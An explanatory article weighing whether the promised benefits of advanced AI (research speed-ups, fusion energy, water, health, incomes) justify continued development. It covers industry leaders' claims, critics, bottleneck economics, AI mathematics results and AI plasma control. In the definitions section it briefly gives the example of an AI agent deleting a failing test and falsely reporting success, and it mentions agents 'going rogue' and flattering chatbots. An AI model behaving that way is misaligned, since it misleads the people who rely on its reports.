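# The Benefits Advanced AI Could Bring in Energy, Water and Human Welfare, and Whether They Justify Continued Development

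## The argument from AI's benefits and its five premises

The argument from AI's benefits is a case for continuing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters hold that such systems would do scientific research far faster than people can, and that this research would bring cheap clean energy, abundant fresh water, better health and higher incomes. Stopping, in their view, would mean giving up these benefits. The heads of the leading AI companies often make this argument, and several warn in the same interviews and essays that the technology could end in disaster. Few people deny that the benefits would be welcome, but there is disagreement about whether they would arrive, who would get them and how much risk they are worth.

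### Basic terms

Advanced AI is AI that performs at or above the level of human experts in most intellectual work, including research. A single such system could take a chemistry project from first idea to finished paper, then do the same in economic history. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might answer in a week a question that would take the world's physicists decades.

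Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". Both kinds of system count as advanced AI. In American news reports, "superintelligence" may mean AI in general, because President Donald Trump signed an order in September 2026 renaming AI "superintelligence".

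Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If a programmer asks an AI agent to deal with a failing test, a misaligned agent might delete the test and report success instead of fixing the fault in the program. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. AI systems permanently taking over the world's armies and factories would be one, even if everyone survived.

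Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, to leave time for safety work. For example, companies could agree to take two years to make an advance they could make in one. A pause is a temporary halt. During a six-month pause, for example, no company would train a model more capable than the best existing one.

As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) write in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that companies have reported "mounting examples" of agents going rogue. In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis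 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

### The five premises

Supporters rarely lay the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI greatly speeds up research.
2. Faster research becomes delivered energy, water, health and income.
3. These gains need AI more capable than today's.
4. The gains outweigh the added risk of catastrophe.
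5. The gains reach people widely.

Each premise can be partly true, and how far it holds affects the ones after it. If research goes ten times faster but power stations take as long as ever to license and build, premise 1 holds, premise 2 mostly fails for energy, and the benefit in premise 4 is smaller while the risk is unchanged. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but a benefit that today's AI could deliver if used well is not a reason to build stronger AI. Premise 5 concerns fairness as well as the size of the gain, because an existential catastrophe would fall on everyone, including people who had received none of the benefits.

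### Who makes the argument

The most detailed statement of the argument is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then considers what could follow within five to ten years if everything goes right, concentrating on physical health, mental health, poverty, governance and the meaning of work. Energy appears only in a longer list of other applications. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system. He treats the benefits as a reason to work on the risks, which he presents as the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future.

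Hassabis is the main advocate of the argument for energy and water. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicted that AI would have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with new clean energy sources and faster drug discovery. He wrote that it might even lead to a point where "resources are no longer the limiting factor for human progress". He had already told Fortune (2026) to expect a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with breakthroughs in fusion or solar power. He thinks solving fusion would help solve many other problems, including water supply, because nearly free clean power would make desalination plants practical almost anywhere.

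Hassabis also argues that AI is necessary. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he doubted that countries would act together quickly enough on climate change, and saw no way to solve it except through more technology, some of it AI-assisted. He described AI as "almost like the cavalry". This is about as close as any of the company heads comes to defending premise 3, but it falls short because solving climate change with AI's help may not require AI stronger than what already exists.

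Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, made the broadest promise. Speaking beside Trump outside the West Wing of the White House on 29 September 2026, after a lunch for technology executives, he told reporters that the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", meaning a high standard of living for all rather than the modest floor of a universal basic income. With robots and superintelligence, he added, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here". *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that jobs had always changed.

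Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, a news analysis for Gulf News, listed what would have to happen together for the abundance Musk promises: much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, AI medicine that is demonstrably better than existing medicine, and plentiful energy. The last condition complicates adding the company heads' promises together, because Hassabis expects plentiful energy to result from advanced AI, while Musk's abundance depends on it.

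Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) of "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but said this outcome "is not guaranteed". His best-known statement comes from an October interview with Politico for the first edition of Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast, and it spread through headlines that changed the wording. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Altman said society ought to "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and for "people having the agency". Stanciuc quoted the interview without having seen all of it.

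Altman narrowed the claim in the rest of what he told Politico. The bad things he had in mind were hacks, scams and other misuse, and he would not give up AI's benefits for a guarantee that none would happen. He did not extend this to the gravest dangers, including a serious loss of human control over AI systems. He was therefore defending the acceptance of ordinary harms, which societies already accept from cars and the internet. This does not settle premise 4, because building more capable AI adds some chance of losing control of it, even if nobody chooses that result. Altman's rule does not specify how large a chance would be too large.

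### Who rejects it, and where

Critics tend to dispute different premises, often without saying which. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), a commentary from a programme of the Post Carbon Institute, objects that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do, and that the benefits are far fewer than advertised. This disputes premises 1 and 2 together, and it has held up better for some benefits than for others. In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026. In mathematics research, at least, AI has delivered what was promised. But a proof needs no factory or clinical trial, and much of the objection still applies to benefits that do.

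The columnist Lance Ulanoff disputes premise 2 in *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream* (TechRadar, July 2026). He argues that AI cannot transform how people get goods and services or alter "the fundamentals of resources and energy", and that it uses a lot of electricity and water itself. He is right that supplies are finite, but Hassabis's argument depends on new knowledge making usable energy much cheaper, not on infinite supplies. Whether new knowledge can do that is a question of physics and engineering that neither an essay about abundance nor a column against it can answer.

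Neither side gives premise 3 much attention. The strongest example of AI's usefulness in science is probably AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold supports premise 1 by showing that AI can speed up research. But critics could also use it to argue against premise 3, because it is a specialised tool and nothing like AGI.

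The angriest response to Altman's remark concerned premise 4. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) reported critics' horror at the idea of accepting bad things for AI's sake. Much of that anger is about the harms Altman was willing to accept, which are serious but survivable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more fundamental objection. They expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, and they want governments to forbid it. If they are right, no benefits could justify building it, because nobody would be alive to enjoy them.

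The reporter who answered Musk was disputing premise 5, and American health care lends the objection some support. Stanciuc's report on the White House event contrasts Musk's promise with figures for the United States. Americans spent $14,775 each on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet they live about 3.7 years less, and about 26.7 million of them had no health insurance at any time in 2025. A country can have good medicine that doesn't reach everyone who lives there. Hilotin similarly points out that nobody has yet demonstrated the economics or the means of distribution that the universal access in Musk's forecast would require.

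Altman shares part of this worry. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. Some people think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should control it and share the gains. Altman told Politico that he understood this view, but he called the arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off". His answer to premise 5 is wide public access to the technology, which spreads both the gains and the means of misuse.

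### The interests of the people making the case

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all lead companies that sell AI, so they have an interest in promoting it. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can come off "like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for praising what you already own. He gave this as one reason Anthropic had talked so little about the upside. Altman's view is nearly the opposite. In an interview covered by Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he complained that the field has not done a very good job of explaining the benefits.

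Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to begin its first human trial by the end of the year. Investors therefore funded the company before any of its drugs had reached a patient. Hassabis told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition of AGI for various reasons, including to raise money.

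Warnings about AI can serve an AI company's interests too. Altman called the next generation of models "sobering for everybody" and, four days later, said that now was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that neither claim was false and that OpenAI needed people to believe both.

None of this makes the argument wrong, and some people who accept all or part of it do not run AI companies. The newspaper columnist Majid Rafizadeh asked in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (2026) for more attention to what advanced AI would mean once it arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But given the conflict of interest, there is no reason to take the company heads' word for how large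 the benefits will be or when they will come. Those claims need evidence that does not depend on who presents it.

### Full speed, pacing, pause or ban

There are at least four positions on what to do next. The closest to Trump's is to continue developing AI at full speed. On the day of the White House lunch, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology whose effects he expects to exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) attributed his stance partly to a wish to outpace China and partly to advice from former White House AI adviser David Sacks and from Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on. But Trump also announced that day that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology.

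Several of the people who promise the most from AI also favour pacing its development. In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman backed him within the day. Musk also called for giving safety measures time to catch up. Hassabis goes further and proposes, in his July essay, an American standards body funded mostly by industry under federal oversight. The leading labs would at first voluntarily submit models to it up to 30 days before release. Passing its tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grew.

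A pause would stop developers from building or deploying more capable models for a fixed time, or until they met some safety condition. A ban would forbid superintelligence, or all AI beyond a set level, with no end date. Neither has to affect existing models, so hospitals and laboratories could keep using them.

The meaning of premise 4 depends on which of these alternatives the benefits are compared with. Only a permanent ban would give up the additional benefits for good. A pause or slower development would delay them, which would still do real harm, because some people would die before receiving a new treatment that would otherwise have reached them in time. A person could consistently think the benefits worth the risk if the alternative were never building advanced AI, and still prefer a two-year delay that made a catastrophe much less likely.

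## How much faster research would speed up the world

The progress lost to a two-year delay depends on how much the world would otherwise have made in those two years. If advanced AI made all progress ten times faster, the world would make twenty years of ordinary progress without the delay and two with it. The difference would be far smaller if experiments, construction and permits set the pace. Premise 1 concerns the speed of research, and premise 2 concerns how far a research result is from something people can use.

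### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei approaches the question using the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour, land or capital, is the extra output that one more unit of it brings, and it depends on what else is scarce. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because limited data and social constraints would hold back progress.

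He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many projects need experiments in sequence, because each result determines what to try next. Six rounds of a two-month mouse experiment take a year, no matter how clever the researchers are.

A lack of data can also slow research. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

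He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend the useful forecast by only about ten days.

Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work but have had less effect than they could. An aligned AI would not break the law to get round such obstacles. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight than he does on human failings and on existing institutions and laws.

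Physical laws are the only absolute limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The other four limits can loosen with time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help redesign the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them later. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine, because even a smarter system has to wait for experiments to finish.

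### The compressed 21st century

Amodei applies this reasoning to biology in his best-known estimate. He predicts that AI could fit the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

He claims that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year. These are typically new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He argues that a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries come. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.

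The AI he has in mind would work as a "virtual biologist", not only analysing data but also inventing methods and directing experiments through laboratory robots or human staff. Since many discoveries do not depend on one another, millions of copies could pursue them at once. He concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He is even open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time.

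Amodei calls this a guess, and two of the arguments for it are weaker than they look. The delay over CRISPR is obvious only in hindsight. Bacteria have many other odd features that never led to anything, and an AI searching for the next CRISPR would have to test many of those too. Repeated success by the same researchers could reflect the money, equipment and students that successful laboratories attract, as well as talent. If those resources explain much of the pattern, adding intelligence alone would speed up discovery less than tenfold. Even if discovery were ten times faster, new drugs would still have to go through trials.

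### A formula for bottlenecks

A short formula called Amdahl's law shows how much the slow steps limit the overall speedup. The computer architect Gene Amdahl used this reasoning to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. A share *f* of that is thinking work, such as reading, designing and analysing, and the remaining 1 − *f* is physical work or waiting. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the thinking takes *f*/*s* and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

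1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI could think 100 times faster than people, a project that is one-quarter thinking would take 0.75 + 0.0025 = 0.7525 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. A four-year project would finish in about three years. A project that is 80% thinking would take 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, a speed-up of about 4.8 times, so four years would shrink to about ten months. These shares are illustrative, and real ones vary by project.

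Infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on this, giving speed-ups of 1.33 and 5. AI that thinks 100 times faster could finish a project in a tenth of the time only if thinking made up about 91% of the original work.

But the formula holds the speed of the slow steps fixed, and Amodei expects AI to change it. AI could choose more informative experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed, or run a robotic laboratory overnight. If AI also made the physical work five times faster, the project that is one-quarter thinking would speed up by 6.6 times instead of 1.3. In such a project, speeding up the slow steps helps far more than speeding up the thinking further.

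The formula also describes a single project, while a field can run many at once. If each project finished 1.3 times faster and laboratories ran 7.5 times as many at once, the field would produce about ten times as many results a year, which is close to what Amodei imagines. Laboratories would also need about 7.5 times as many benches and microscopes. Until someone paid for and built those, AI might produce promising ideas faster than anyone could test them.

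### Reasons to expect slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that forecasts like Amodei's underestimate how long the slow steps take. The central claim of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that AI's transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventing AI methods, making useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and adapt to them.

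Their main historical comparison is factory electrification. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI makes an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive. That is too low for software development now that agents can finish a day's work alone, so the figures are better evidence of slow adoption than of how much AI can do.

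Narayanan also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which bears directly on premise 1 because slow adoption would then slow improvement in AI itself. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. The argument is convincing for work where answers can only be tested in the real world, but much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds and AI can practise without customers.

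The normal-technology view also leaves out superintelligence, the possibility that most worries or excites its opponents. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their forecast therefore gives little guidance on what would happen if somebody built it. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from its logic alone. They note that the prevalence of AI companions, and some of the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, including those measured in decades.

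Some economists reach a similar conclusion from the idea of weak links. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, despite the quality of its other parts. An economy has weak links too, because most products require many different tasks and the worst-performing ones hold back the rest. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

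The history of computing supports him. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The American economy still kept growing at about 2% a year. The bottleneck formula gives a similar result for a single industry. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so setting *f* at 0.02 and *s* at infinity raises output by only about 2%.

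Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built these ideas into a model of the economy as a collection of tasks. They found that machines' productivity on individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

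Their forecasts depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, though, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Weak links thus delay large gains for as long as they remain, but no one can tell from the idea alone how long that will be.

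Jones also warns that the gravest risks could arrive before the largest benefits, which matters for premise 4. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but damage to a single link can cause a disaster. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming but ordinary at everything else to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

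### Reasons to expect faster change

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years, without arguing why progress would stop there. Greenblatt expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beats top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control goes as fast as possible.

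That means about 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months. It also means expanding into space, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries only about ten thousand times as much energy as people use. No heavy industry has grown that fast. Bacteria double far faster, so machinery that copies itself quickly is physically possible, but nobody has built any. Greenblatt's forecast depends on AI designing such machinery and getting it to work within a few years.

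*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this might begin. In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to operate them. Robots able to do all manual work would remove that limit, because they could build factories that make more robots. The paper calls the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" and predicts that it would feed back into AI progress, but that it would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots. In the formula, robots would shrink the share of work that AI cannot speed up.

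This is a serious objection to the weak-links forecasts, which depend on some tasks remaining hard to automate. It is less damaging to Amodei's view, because he and Greenblatt are partly answering different questions. Greenblatt describes what could happen at full speed, while Amodei thinks the pace in his essay is already close to what society could absorb "without extreme turbulence" and expects an aligned AI to respect laws and human wishes. If people choose to go slowly, that choice is also a bottleneck, and robots can't remove it.

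### Mathematics and the experimental sciences

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence so far for premise 1. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal versions of Claude, the company's AI model. djbinder finds no precedent for these events in the history of science. The pace may not last, since AI could be working through a backlog of problems that happened to be within its reach.

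The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those 372, or about one in every 17 problems attempted. The results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Only a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole run cost about $400,000 to $4 million.

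Almost none of Amodei's limits apply to mathematical proofs, where nearly all of the work is thinking. Checking can also be automated, and 42% of the OpenAI results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done so. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Even in mathematics, some of the delay has moved from finding proofs to checking and understanding them.

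Solving these problems has not yet changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, but the speedup over the usual method is far too small to notice. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians have understood them, or AI has taken over that job too. The history of mathematics supports his view, though uses have often taken decades to appear. For now, the results support premise 1 far better than premise 2.

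The experimental sciences are harder to judge, partly because they have few problems that a single argument can settle. AlphaFold is the best test so far. It made predicting a protein's shape quick and cheap from 2020, yet the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, had still not begun its first human trial in May 2026. This shows that a breakthrough in one step can leave years of work in the others. But drug discovery has always been slow, so one company's schedule cannot show that AI failed to speed it up.

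Some of that work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from papers. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that their intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft" to him. Narayanan's argument about learning by doing suggests that an AI might have to acquire that intuition in the laboratory, at the speed of the experiments. Energy research needs both kinds of work. An AI might improve the theory of a fusion plasma in an afternoon, but the reactor that tests the theory could still take years to build.

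## Energy: fusion, grids, new materials and the power AI itself uses

Hassabis's hope of nearly free clean power depends largely on fusion, the process that powers the sun. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most designs for power plants use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which fuse into helium and release a fast neutron. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed. To reach that speed, the fuel must be heated to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma.

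A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls, because contact would cool the plasma and could damage the walls. Coils around the chamber produce part of the field, and an electric current in the plasma produces the rest.

The plasma is hard to hold still. Tokamaks work best when the plasma's cross-section is taller than it is wide, so coils above and below pull it into that shape. If the plasma drifts slightly upwards, the upper coils pull harder and the lower ones more weakly, so it drifts further. The control system has a few thousandths of a second to correct each drift. If it is too late, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse, dumping its heat into the metal.

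Physicists measure performance by Q, the fusion power coming out of the plasma divided by the heating power going in:

Q = fusion power / heating power.

In 1997 the JET tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of about 0.67. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that only one machine has ever passed Q = 1. That machine is the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a fuel pellet instead of confining the fuel with magnets. When it first passed Q = 1, in December 2022, about 2 megajoules of laser light released about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

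A power plant therefore needs a Q well above 1. Suppose half the electricity its heating systems use reaches the plasma as heat, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. Putting 50 megawatts into the plasma then takes 100 megawatts of electricity. At Q = 1, the turbines receive 100 megawatts of heat and produce only 40 megawatts of electricity. At Q = 4, they produce 100, which just covers the heating. At Q = 10, they produce 220, leaving 120 megawatts to run the rest of the plant and to sell.

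### Teaching a network to hold a plasma

Controlling a tokamak used to require a separate controller for each coil. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced all 19 controllers on the TCV tokamak with a single neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score.

The researchers trained the network in a simulator, a program that calculates how the plasma moves when the coil voltages change. They chose a target position and shape for the plasma and defined a reward, a number that rises as the simulated plasma gets closer to the target. The network began with more or less random voltages. After each batch of simulated runs, the training program adjusted the network to make high-scoring choices more likely. The researchers then connected the trained network to the real tokamak, where it read the sensors and set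 the voltages thousands of times a second.

Learning on the real machine would have been too slow. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) explains that TCV can sustain a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Even running day and night, it would produce less than five minutes of plasma a day. Simulators had drawbacks too, because simulating one second of plasma took many hours of computer time and TCV's condition changed from day to day.

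On the real machine, the trained controller took over a plasma near the top of the chamber, shaped it, moved it down, held it still, steered it back and ended the run safely. The researchers also produced a shape close to the one proposed for the ITER tokamak in France, a pair of separate plasmas that nobody had stabilised in TCV before, and a "snowflake", which could spread exhaust heat over more of the wall. To get a new shape, they changed the target and trained a suitable controller.

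This was an advance in research because physicists could test new plasma shapes without designing new controllers by hand. It brought a power plant only slightly closer, since conventional controllers could already hold a plasma in TCV, and TCV is a small research machine not built to produce net energy.

In May 2024 DeepMind released TORAX, an open-source simulator that predicts temperature, density and electric current in the core of a plasma. TORAX is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the result. A search program can use that information to move towards better settings instead of guessing.

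Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, in October 2025. *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes three joint projects: simulating the plasma in CFS's tokamak, searching for the magnet currents, fuel injection and heating that would yield the most energy, and training controllers to sweep exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot. DeepMind's plasma simulator, TORAX, can run millions of virtual experiments before the tokamak is switched on. Devon Battaglia of CFS said TORAX had saved the team "countless hours", which is believable, but it is hard to tell how much sooner fusion power would arrive as a result. Google has also invested in CFS, so neither partner is a neutral judge of the work.

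### SPARC and the date of the first plant

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building its tokamak, SPARC, in Devens, Massachusetts. In August 2026 chief executive Bob Mumgaard said it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Four days later Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote that the company would start operating SPARC "in coming months". It will begin with low-power plasmas and work up to Q > 1.

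CFS has good reasons to be confident of reaching that milestone. It designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall far short of its design and still pass 1. Operators can also either run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with a fairly calm plasma or use a weaker field with a plasma at higher pressure.

Strong magnets matter because the pressure a field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore gives about 16 times (2⁴) as much fusion power from the same volume. ITER's design field is 5.3 tesla, so by this rule SPARC's stronger field could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre, in a far smaller machine.

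AI had little to do with the magnets. They rely on a family of superconductors that physicists discovered in the 1980s, and CFS built large prototypes in 2021 and 2024 that showed its design worked. By August 2026 its engineers had tested 13 of the main production magnets. If SPARC passes Q = 1, AI will probably have saved time on planning and tuning, but the magnets will have contributed more.

Trabish reports that experts remain divided over how soon fusion could become a commercial business. CFS plans to follow SPARC with a power plant called ARC in Virginia, and in 2024 it gave the early 2030s as its target. Proctor (2026) reports in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* that the company has since published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. The history of energy technology suggests a longer wait. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the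 International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, looked at inventions ranging from air conditioning to solar panels. It found that they took more than 30 years on average to reach their first commercial use, and another 20 to reach a mass market.

That average is a poor guide to any single technology, and tokamaks, which date from the 1950s, have already taken longer. The disagreement is mostly about what work remains after Q > 1. If it is ordinary engineering, money and good management could finish it within a decade, but if it includes problems nobody has solved at full scale, the early 2030s look very optimistic.

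### What better control does not solve

One such problem is neutron damage to the reactor walls. Neutrons carry about four-fifths of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, and magnetic fields can't confine them because they have no electric charge. They hit the surrounding structure and knock atoms out of place, which can make metal swell and become brittle. Engineers would have to test how any tougher alloy behaves after years of bombardment, but no existing machine can reproduce the conditions inside a working fusion plant.

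Fuel supply is another problem. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms of it, more than the few tens of kilograms in the world's civilian stock. Plants will have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so very few neutrons can be wasted. Designers plan to make up for losses by adding beryllium or lead, in which one incoming neutron can knock out two.

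Nobody has run a complete system of this kind on a tokamak. In July 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) joined LIBRTI, a British research programme on making tritium from lithium (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026).

The main obstacle to nearly free fusion power is the high cost of building the plant, since the fuel would cost very little. Suppose a 400-megawatt plant cost $4 billion, ran 90% of the time and had to pay its investors 8% of the cost each year. It would produce about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what 300,000 American homes use. Paying the investors would add about $100 to the price of every megawatt-hour, before wages or repairs. The plant would have to cost about $800 million to bring that down to $20.

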